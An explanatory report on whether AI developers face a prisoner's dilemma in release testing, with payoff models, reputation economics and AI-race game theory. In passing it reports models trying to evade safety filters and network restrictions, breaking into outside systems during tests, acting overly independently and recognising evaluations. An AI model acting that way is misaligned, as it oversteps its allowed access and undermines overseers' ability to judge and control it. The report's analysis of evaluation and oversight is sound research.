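# The Prisoner's Dilemma in AI Release Decisions

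## What a release decision involves and what the prisoner's dilemma is

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test each new AI model before they sell access to it. Testing takes time, and a rival may release a competing model while the tests are still running. Some people therefore argue that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by testing less, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all tested thoroughly. The tests at issue look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for failures of alignment. Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably does what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching.

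### From a finished model to its release

Pre-release evaluation usually starts before the model is finished. Anthropic describes its process in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards published at release. The company tests snapshots (saved copies of the model) at several points in training, and bases its final judgement on the version it means to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots. The tests cover chemical and biological weapons, hacking, harmful requests, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and how it behaves when operating a computer on its own. To assess alignment, Anthropic runs an automated audit of the model's behaviour, reviews the training data, examines the model's internal workings and monitors what the model does inside the company.

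Some of these methods take much more effort than others. A computer can run and score an automated test. An uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, needs human participants, and Anthropic says it may skip such trials for a model that does not push the frontier of capability. Red-teaming also needs specialists, who try to get past the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questions. Quick checks can mislead because, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a model may answer properly at first and give way only after a user has slowly changed the context.

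Developers do most of this work themselves. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 evaluations itself, with outside contributors such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI uses outsiders to run independent evaluations, review its methods and try the model on expert tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to two versions of the model and the raw text of its reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

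Outside testers are also short of time and computing power. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that in some cases they now get days with a model instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection with a cap on its use, and larger tests need more and more computing power. The head of one testing company said that a harder hacking test would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so they have to stay on good terms with the companies. The law is beginning to change this. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already obliges its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information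 and time.

A finding can change the terms of a release without stopping it. Anthropic could not say with confidence whether Opus 5 would significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it treated the model as having that ability and applied the matching protections, including real-time filters and controls against model theft. Other findings do not affect the decision to deploy, which was Anthropic's judgment when some misaligned behaviour increased in its earlier Claude Opus 4.6, including overly independent action when the model operated a computer. Delay is most likely when a finding requires a safeguard that does not exist yet, or when the developer decides to train the problem away. Retraining changes the model, so the developer has to repeat at least some of the tests.

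A model can also be dangerous before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing. OpenAI has moved some way towards earlier testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company promised this in September without naming a partner or setting terms of access. In November it signed agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but found that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

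### The prisoner's dilemma and its neighbours

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later gave it its name and story. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both receive a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

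Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting". If both players cooperate, each gets the reward, R, and if both defect, each gets the punishment, P. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation, T, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For AI developers, cooperating means a thorough release (finish the evaluation and release later) and defecting means a quick release (cut the evaluation short and release sooner). Developers' payoffs may or may not follow this order.

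Cooperation in this game is a dominated strategy, meaning that another choice gives the player a higher payoff whatever the rivals do. Defecting is better against a cooperator because T is greater than R, and against a defector because P is greater than S. The game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own, is for both to defect. Players need to know only their own payoffs to choose defection, so a developer that was certain of its rival's restraint would still release quickly.

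Small changes to the payoffs produce different games:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (T, R, P, S) | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 3, 2, 1, 0 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T, R > P and P > S | 3, 4, 3, 0 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 3, 2, 0, 1 | One defects, the other cooperates |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 3, 1, 2, 0 | Both defect |

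In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each will go for the stag if sufficiently sure that the other will too, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each expects. In chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players, and each wants to defect only if the other cooperates. The online text *Social Dilemmas* gives the example of a busy parent who would like someone else to bring the refreshments to a school party, but would rather bring everything than see the party cancelled. In deadlock, defection is dominant and the players also prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Two developers in deadlock therefore have no shared problem to solve, although the outcome may well be a problem for the public.

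Whether reassurance or an enforceable agreement would help depends on which of these games developers are in. Credible reassurance can be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, reassurance doesn't help unless something also changes the payoffs. In deadlock, the players would reject an agreement even if someone could enforce it.

### What a buyer can learn about a model

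The profit from a quick release depends on what customers notice. Economists sort a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search quality before paying and an experience quality by using the product. The buyer cannot judge a credence quality even after use. Car repair is a credence good because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether the mechanic replaced a part that was still sound.

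A model's price is a search quality, and its speed is close to one, since a buyer can time the answers in a short trial. Capability is mainly an experience quality. Scores on benchmarks (standard tests) give some indication in advance, but a firm finds out whether a model can do its work by giving it that work. The scores may also be getting less informative. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

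Alignment is mostly a credence quality. Users soon notice when a model ignores plain instructions, but they may not notice failures that are rare or well hidden. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company, it caught the model trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. If the same rate held for customers, more than nine in ten of those who sent 1,000 requests would never meet such an attempt, and the rest would still have to recognise it. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure of it. A reader who cannot check the answer cannot tell this from justified confidence. Even specialists have trouble judging alignment, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test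 weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked why competing AI companies might invest too little in safety. They started with the usual reasons companies make safe products: customers pay more for safety, accidents hurt reputations, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. They argued that each of these incentives may work less well for AI.

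Customers cannot pay more for safety that they cannot assess. Askell and colleagues compared a complex AI system to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect. Customers could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but that exposes everyone to the accidents, some of which may be irreversible. Companies may also misjudge their own systems, and an overconfident company will test too little without meaning to.

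Liability has a different weakness. Much of the harm from an AI system may be an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the company or its customers. A large enough disaster could also exceed what the company and its insurer can pay, which gives the company a reason to discount the worst cases. Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that develops faster than regulation does, and companies can relocate. Askell and colleagues saw little regulation aimed at AI in 2019. There is more now, and Anthropic maintains a compliance framework for the EU's code and a Californian law on frontier AI, but it is still difficult to judge a system from outside.

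Competition makes this worse. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its expected position in the race improves and its rivals' positions worsen, so they have a reason to cut back too. Once all have done so, they hold roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, this is because regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of failure.

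Askell and colleagues describe something somewhat broader than a prisoner's dilemma. They call it a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest, given what it expects the others to do. A stag hunt between distrustful players also fits that definition. They present the paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. They assume that companies care only about profit, although they do not believe this, and they leave open whether AI development will turn out to be a collective action problem at all.

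Their five factors that make cooperation easier follow from one comparison. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company should cooperate if

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P.

High trust means a higher p, and shared upside means a higher R. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives examples of the remaining factors. Low exposure raises S, so that a company loses less by cooperating alone. A manufacturer that gave up lead solder to meet EU rules had little to fear from competitors that kept using it, because they could not sell in the EU. Low advantage reduces T, as with USB connectors, where a maker that departs from the standard has a plug that fits almost no other devices. Shared downside reduces P. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up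 and paid for its own inspection body, because a failure at one plant harms the whole industry.

With the stag hunt payoffs in the table, a player should cooperate once p exceeds 75%. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, no value of p is high enough, so trust alone cannot justify cooperation. Either T must first fall below R, which turns the game into a stag hunt, or S must rise above P, which turns it into chicken.

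The case for a prisoner's dilemma in AI releases therefore rests on two assumptions. The first is that buyers cannot tell how well aligned a model is. If they could, a developer that cut its tests short would have to accept fewer sales or a lower price, and would be less tempted to do so. The second is that releasing first gives a company an advantage, because customers find it costly to switch and the company gets early access to scarce data, hardware and staff. Askell and colleagues conceded that the second assumption may be false for AI. Companies that enter later can build on the leader's research, know more about the market and face clearer rules, and some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of going first.

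## When thorough evaluation is the losing choice in a two-developer model

A small model of two developers can include both assumptions and show how hard alignment must be to observe, and how large the first-mover advantage must be, before rushing a release becomes the better choice. The model is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic easy.

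### The model and its two conditions

Two developers share a market worth V, and each starts with half of it. Each has a finished model and must choose between evaluating it thoroughly and releasing it quickly, without knowing what the other will do. If both make the same choice, they keep their halves. If only one releases quickly, it takes a share f of the whole market from its rival by being first. However, with probability r buyers can tell which developer was thorough, and then a share d of the market moves to that developer. On average the quick developer gains V(f − rd), which can be negative.

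Thorough evaluation costs c, mostly for staff and computing power. It cuts the chance of a serious failure by x, because the developer finds and fixes some problems before customers get the model. A failure costs the developer L in lawsuits, refunds and lost business. It also costs the rival M, because a bad enough failure could frighten customers away from AI models in general or lead regulators to restrict both companies.

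Take a developer whose rival is thorough. If it switches from a thorough to a quick release, it gains V(f − rd) in customers and saves c, but its expected losses from failure rise by xL. Now suppose that the rival is quick. By hurrying too, the developer keeps the customers it would have lost by coming last, and gives up those it would have won by being visibly thorough. It again saves c and takes on xL. The sum is the same in both cases:

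gain from haste = V(f − rd) + c − xL.

Quick release is therefore dominant when V(f − rd) + c exceeds xL.

The other condition compares the two outcomes in which the developers act alike. If both move from quick to thorough evaluation, no customers change hands. Each pays c, saves xL because its own model fails less often, and saves xM because its rival's does. Both are better off when x(L + M) exceeds c. If both conditions hold, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

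The harm to the rival, M, appears only in the second condition, because a developer deciding alone has no reason to count it, however large it is. The customers gained by hurrying appear only in the first condition, because one developer gains them at the other's expense, and neither gains any if both hurry.

### A worked example

Let V be 100, f 0.15, r zero and c 4. A model fails 10% of the time after a quick release and 2% of the time after a thorough one, so x is 0.08. A failure costs its maker 50 and the rival 150. The payoffs to one developer are then:

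| Its choice | Rival thorough | Rival quick |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 50 − 4 − 1 − 3 = 42 (reward) | 50 − 15 − 4 − 1 − 15 = 15 (sucker) |
| Quick | 50 + 15 − 5 − 3 = 57 (temptation) | 50 − 5 − 15 = 30 (punishment) |

The last two numbers subtracted in each cell are the developer's expected losses from its own failures and from its rival's. A developer gains 15 by rushing, whatever its rival does, but if both rush, each ends up 12 worse off than if both had tested.

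The dilemma does not depend on the assumption, which may look odd, that a failure harms the rival three times as much as its maker. The high M makes the gap between 42 and 30 easy to see. In this example, testing costs 4 and reduces the developer's own expected losses by exactly 4, so any harm to the rival makes mutual thoroughness better for both. The dilemma can arise even with no harm to the rival. If L were 100 and M zero, testing would save each developer 8 for a cost of 4, but both would still hurry because the 15 in customers outweighs the net saving of 4.

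### What would make haste stop paying

Suppose that visible thoroughness would move 30% of the market, so d is 0.3. The gain from haste then depends on whether buyers can see who was thorough and on whether there is a first-mover advantage:

| | First-mover advantage (f = 0.15) | No first-mover advantage (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety hidden (r = 0) | 15 | 0 |
| Safety visible (r = 1) | −15 | −30 |

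A developer has a reason to hurry only in the top left case, where safety is hidden and there is a first-mover advantage. If safety is hidden but there is no first-mover advantage, the developer is indifferent between hurrying and testing, and a slightly larger loss from failure would make it prefer testing. If safety is visible, the developer loses by hurrying even though it gets the early customers. So in this example the argument depends on both assumptions, as Askell and colleagues supposed.

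Haste can be the losing choice even if buyers cannot always tell which developer was thorough. With the first-mover advantage in place, the gain from haste is 15 − 30r, which turns negative once r passes one half, because f is half of d. If visible thoroughness moved only 15% of the market, buyers who could always tell would still only cancel the advantage of going first. Whether there is a dilemma therefore depends on three quantities that researchers would have to measure: how many customers a lead brings, how often buyers can tell, and how many of them switch when they can.

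The alternative is to make failure more expensive for the developer responsible. With r at zero, haste stops being profitable only when L exceeds 237.5, nearly five times the original figure and more than twice the value of the whole market. A large company with other businesses could lose that much, but a company whose whole value lies in this market could not, because its owners can lose no more than they have invested. The threshold is high because thorough testing lowers the chance of failure by only eight percentage points, so each extra unit of liability adds just 0.08 to the expected cost of haste. A penalty for skipping the tests would need to be only slightly above 15 if someone were certain to notice. The two remedies can also be combined. If buyers can tell a quarter of the time, L has to exceed about 144.

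Better tests would give developers a stronger common interest in restraint but leave each with almost the same reason to defect. If thorough evaluation removed every failure, x would rise from 0.08 to 0.10. The gain from mutual thoroughness would then rise from 12 to 16, while the gain from haste would fall only from 15 to 14.

### When the game changes

So far the quick developer has gained exactly what the thorough one lost, but in practice the two amounts can differ. An early release may attract people who had not used AI models before, in which case the quick developer gains more than its rival loses. The thorough developer may also lose more than customers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI systems, includes one in which the head of machine learning at a fictional company must choose between finishing the alignment work and rushing a release. If she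 delays alone, the rival takes nearly all the business, and she may also lose much of her team. Losing staff would hurt the thorough developer even if the rival gained nothing from it.

Let g be the share of the market that a developer gains by being alone first, and h the share's worth that it loses by being alone last. The gain from haste is now V(g − rd) + c − xL against a thorough rival and V(h − rd) + c − xL against a quick one. With the other numbers of the example, and buyers who can tell one time in three, the reward for visible thoroughness is worth 10 on average. Haste then pays against a thorough rival only if g is above 0.10, and against a quick rival only if h is above 0.10:

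| Gain from being alone first (g) | Loss from being alone last (h) | T, R, P, S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 47, 42, 30, 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 37, 42, 30, 25 | Stag hunt |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 47, 42, 30, 35 | Chicken |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 37, 42, 30, 35 | None of these: both test |

The game becomes a stag hunt when a developer gains little from a lead but loses a lot by falling behind. Neither developer wants to be first, and each rushes only because it fears the other will. With the payoffs in the table, testing is the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test too.

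The developers are playing chicken when a lead is valuable but falling behind does little harm. Then one developer hurries and the other prefers to finish its tests, because most of its customers will wait and the market is already exposed to one risky model. The developer that hurries does better, so each wants to be that one. If neither can tell who will give way, they may both hurry by mistake.

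A deadlock arises when haste is dominant and c exceeds x(L + M), so that testing costs the pair more than it saves them. In the original example, this happens if a thorough evaluation costs more than 16. It also happens if the tests are poor. If they lowered the chance of failure only from 10% to 9%, each developer would get 28 from mutual thoroughness and 30 from mutual haste. The public might still want an agreement, because neither L nor M includes harm to people outside the two companies. If a failure would harm those people enough, testing is worth its cost to society even though it isn't to the developers.

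A developer that looks only at its next release may see a deadlock where one that looks several years ahead sees a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development each round, with per-round payoffs of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Two unsafe players therefore do better in any single round than two safe ones, but an unsafe player also builds up a risk of ending with nothing. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe each expect 68 multiplied by the probability of escaping that loss. Once the accumulated risk passes about 13%, both would have done better by being safe.

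### The dispute over which game it is

Most of the published debate over which game applies is about a larger contest, the race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between baseline development and accelerated development, which shifts resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance, b. If either accelerates, both lose K, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled system, new weapons or a war between great powers.

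A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from one half to 1 − b. It gains (0.5 − b)(A − B) from this but loses K. If the gain is larger than K, acceleration is dominant and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If K is larger, mutual restraint also becomes an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and here it has the payoffs of a stag hunt. Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and b is 0.3, so the gain is 12. With K at 10, the payoffs are T = 72, R = 70, P = 60 and S = 48, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With K at 20, they are T = 62, R = 70, P = 50 and S = 38, and a country should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will.

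The model assumes that one country accelerating is enough to cause the full cost K. Once its rival has accelerated, a country that holds back still faces K and only lowers its own chance of winning, so mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large K becomes. The same assumption rules out deadlock, because two countries that both accelerate always end up K worse off than two that do not. Abraham and colleagues mention that the cost might instead rise with the number of countries accelerating, which could change the game. They also discuss chicken, but only under conditions they consider unrealistic, such as a slower country being more likely to arrive first.

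In a second version, the countries keep choosing until AGI arrives, and meanwhile earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Holding back can then be an equilibrium even where the one-off game is a prisoner's dilemma, if its returns in the meantime are higher than those from accelerating while the other country holds back. In the example with K at 10, accelerating is worth a net 2 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an extra return from restraint of about 0.22 per round is enough to cancel this. For companies selling products, the condition would often fail, because the returns in the meantime are revenue, and companies usually release early to earn revenue.

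*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, opposes this view. It responds to people such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be very unstable because breaking out of it would be so tempting. In the essay's model, each side either builds a superintelligent system or does not. If neither builds, both get zero. If one side wins and keeps control of its system, it gains W and the other side loses W. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability u, both sides lose D. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − u)W − uD, compared with zero if neither builds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when u is below W/(W + D) and a stag hunt when u is above it.

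The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as victory is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay treats a ratio of nine as conservative, since doom would mean the permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. It also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. On those figures, the two sides could keep an agreement without enforcement as long as each was sure the other was complying.

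The two models are more similar than their titles suggest. In both, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the prize for getting ahead outweighs the expected harm of a shared catastrophe, and a stag hunt when it does not. They differ on how bad that catastrophe is relative to the prize. The RAND report leaves this open, but expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a common understanding of the risks. The essay assumes that catastrophe is so much worse than victory is good that even a modest probability of it makes the game a stag hunt. Neither measures what leaders believe, and a leader's stated probability of doom does little to show which game they think they are playing unless we also know how bad they think catastrophe would be relative to the prize. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a decision-maker might hope to escape death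 from ageing if superintelligence came soon, which would make victory worth far more to that person. The essay's title also overstates its model's result, since the game is still a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who thinks the risk is low enough.

The result also depends on the assumption that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. If W is 10 and D is 90 but losing has a payoff of −4 rather than −10, two developers that both race can expect to gain when the risk is small. The game is then a deadlock below a risk of about 3%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above that. The essay accepts that deadlock can occur at low risk but treats this as unimportant because the upper threshold does not change.

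Fear of losing doesn't change that upper threshold either. This is the essay's answer to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a side that holds back can't retaliate once its rival has won. But the fear does raise the trust that a stag hunt requires. With W at 10, D at 90 and a risk of 20%, a side should hold back if it is more than 44% sure that the other will too. If the harm from losing is 30 instead of 10, it must be more than 62% sure. Ash's worry is therefore a reason for verification, and the essay and the RAND report agree that verification is needed.

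Other writers had already made parts of the essay's case. Katzke and Futerman (2025) called the contest a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They argued that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argued that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player. A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), supports the opposite view. It starts from a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

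*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that can each race or pause, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if a racing state wins. It measures the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is below about 1.6 and a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the paper's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two limits to about 0.8 and 2.2. A harm of 1.2 therefore produces a prisoner's dilemma at the lower level of uncertainty and a stag hunt at the higher one, and nobody knows the actual level.

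Their model also allows one state to be ahead. The leader may then pause, since it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. Two AI companies could face the same situation if one had a clear lead. Trust would not help them, because the laggard would race even if it were certain the leader would hold back.

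### What carries over to product releases

Much of this dispute concerns states and does not apply to a company deciding when to sell its next model. In both the RAND model and the essay, one side wins a contest that happens once. Companies release models repeatedly, their products stay on the market side by side, and a developer that comes second this time can be first a few months later. The winner also gains less, since a rival can win back the customers that a few weeks' lead brings. Restraint is also a smaller sacrifice, since it means finishing the tests rather than giving up the technology.

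The greatest difference is who bears the loss. The essay's stag hunt depends on a catastrophe that would hurt the side that caused it as much as anyone else, which in the two-developer model means a very large L. An ordinary product failure may mostly harm others, and raising M or the harm to the public does not change the developer's temptation. The company's leaders might count a catastrophe as a loss to themselves, and then a small chance that the next model would cause one could matter more to them than the customers. But they would have to believe that this particular release could cause a catastrophe and that finishing the tests would make one noticeably less likely. In the worked example, if finishing the tests lowered the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand, the leaders would have to consider the catastrophe more than 150 times as bad as losing the whole market before that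 reduction outweighed the gain of 15.

A person can therefore believe that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt and that next month's release is a prisoner's dilemma. Companies may also race towards something they expect to harm them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

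### Limited release as a third choice

Developers can also give a new model to some customers while they finish testing it. Roussel and colleagues suggest a similar middle option for states, which is to do more safety work without pausing, but they expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances.

Suppose that limited release costs the same 4 as thorough evaluation and leaves a 4% chance of failure. Suppose also that it preserves two thirds of the lead, so that the developer gains 10 in customers against a thorough rival and loses only 5 to a quick one. With hidden safety and the other numbers of the first example, the payoffs are:

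| Its choice | Rival thorough | Rival limited | Rival quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 42 | 29 | 15 |
| Limited | 51 | 38 | 24 |
| Quick | 57 | 44 | 30 |

Quick release is still dominant, but it beats limited release by only 6, compared with 15 over thorough release. If buyers rewarded limited release as they would thorough release, they would need to recognise it only a fifth of the time to make quick release unprofitable. The drawback is that limited release beats thorough release by 9 whatever the rival does, so offering it can lead developers who would have evaluated thoroughly to do less, as well as leading those who would have released quickly to be more cautious.

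*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines limited release for models that are good at finding software flaws. A developer can release the model to everyone, release it to defenders first, or withhold it from both attackers and defenders. The two sides then compete over each flaw in weekly rounds. Attackers have to find the flaw and build an exploit, while defenders have to find it and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The developer's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for each week of delay.

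Giving both sides a better model does not help defenders much, because shipping a patch takes longer than preparing an exploit. By the paper's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to have an exploit ready, while a defender with the same model needs about ten to ship a patch. An attacker who has only the older Claude Opus 4.6 needs nearly twelve. Giving defenders early access therefore lets them ship the patch before the exploit is ready, an advantage they would not get if the model were withheld from everyone.

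When there were two flaws, the best head start for defenders in the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was 24 rounds, or about 168 days, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated abilities, releasing to defenders first was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the pair of models. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

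The direction of this result is more reliable than the number of days. The estimates of ability came from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1. The researchers also chose the cost of delay rather than measuring it, picking a value from the range in which the choice of a head start is not trivial. The best head start shrinks as that cost rises, and it is 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. The model also covers only hacking, where defenders can use early access to make repairs. A head start gives no comparable protection against an AI model that misleads its users.

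Most importantly for the prisoner's dilemma, the developer has no rival. If a competitor released an equally capable model to everyone in the fourth week, attackers could use that one, and the remaining twenty weeks would cost the first developer money without protecting anyone. The developer in the model also counts the defenders' welfare in full, whereas a company interested only in profit would count only the part that raised its profit. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers for later work.

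## Whether reputation, disclosure and audits can reward safety that buyers cannot see

In the two-developer model, a developer gains by rushing when buyers rarely find out who was thorough. Economists have studied this kind of market since George Akerlof published *The Market for "Lemons"* in 1970. They have found three ways a careful seller can still be rewarded for quality that buyers cannot inspect. It can build a reputation, publish what it knows, or hire an outsider to vouch for its product. All three work in some markets, but they depend on conditions that AI developers only partly meet.

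### The market for lemons

Akerlof's main example was used cars. Suppose three owners value their cars at $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and buyers value each car 25% more, at $2,500, $5,000 and $7,500. All three cars should change hands. But buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay no more than the average, $5,000, so the owner of the best car keeps it. Buyers can work this out, so they now expect one of the two worse cars, worth $3,750 to them on average. At that price the second owner drops out too. Only the worst car sells, and the market loses five sixths of the possible gains from trade.

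Sellers in Akerlof's used-car market couldn't change the quality of their cars, but an AI developer decides how much to test. Hidden quality is therefore more likely to make careful developers less careful than to drive them out of business. Suppose customers would pay 10 more for a thoroughly tested model and the tests cost 4. Both sides could gain from testing, but a developer that secretly skipped the tests would get the same price and save the 4. Customers who foresee this won't pay the extra 10, so developers don't test.

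In other ways, reputation looks more likely to work for AI than for used cars. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, so buyers can keep track of each by name. Each company also returns to the same customers every few months with a new model, while someone selling a used car may never see the buyer again. Akerlof named guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counteract buyers' uncertainty about quality.

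### When a good name is worth more than a quick release

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981 that a price well above cost keeps a seller honest when no court will enforce a promise of quality. A seller that earns a good margin on every sale will not cheat if the future margins it would lose are worth more than the gain from cheating once. Carl Shapiro added in 1983 that new sellers must first invest in a reputation by selling good products at a loss while they are unknown. The premium they later charge is the return on that investment.

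Let G be the one-time gain from a quick release and m the margin that a trusted developer earns on each release. A unit of profit at the next release is worth δ today, where δ is less than one. Let e be the chance that buyers discover the haste before the next release, in which case they leave for good. The developer then loses m at every later release, which is worth δm + δ²m + δ³m and so on, or δm/(1 − δ) in total. Honesty pays when

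G ≤ e × δm/(1 − δ).

In the worked example of the two-developer model, the gain from rushing a release was 15. With a margin of 10 per release and a discount factor of 0.9, future releases are worth 90, so the chance of exposure must be at least 15/90, or one in six, to deter rushing. At exactly one in six, a developer expects 100 in total whether it tests every model or rushes every one.

The one-in-six figure depends heavily on the margin. If a price war cut the margin to 5, exposure would have to be twice as likely to deter haste. If the margin fell below about 1.7, even certain exposure would not be enough. Price competition can therefore weaken the incentive to protect a reputation, although people often expect competition to discipline sellers. Impatience has the same effect. A developer might be impatient because it needs to raise money before its next release, or because it believes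 that one company will soon pull far ahead of the rest. With a discount factor of 0.5, its future margins are worth only 10, less than it can gain by rushing once.

The calculation also assumes that buyers discover the haste. Usually they see a failure, and careful developers have failures too. In the worked example, a model fails 10% of the time after a quick release and 2% of the time after a thorough one. Suppose that customers leave after any serious failure, and that the cost of 50 to the developer covers only immediate losses such as lawsuits and refunds. Haste then raises the chance of losing the customers by eight percentage points. Because a careful developer may also lose them through bad luck, its future business is worth about 76 rather than 90. The expected penalty for haste is 0.08 × 76, or about 6, against a gain of 15. The margin would have to be nearly 25 per release to deter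 haste.

Failures can also come to light late. If discovery takes three releases longer, the lost margins are worth 66 instead of 90, and the required chance of exposure rises to 23%. A ten-release delay raises it to 48%. The required chance is higher still if the developer uses the delay to rush several more models.

It is also not always clear whom to blame. A harmful answer from a company's chatbot may come from the model, the company's instructions to it, or what the user typed. A failure that frightens customers away from AI in general hurts careful and careless developers alike, so it gives neither a reason to change. The best-known incidents of 2026 were easier to attribute. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude models got into the real systems of outside organisations. But both incidents happened during the companies' own security tests, and METR examined them,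 according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Customers would have learned little about either incident from using the products.

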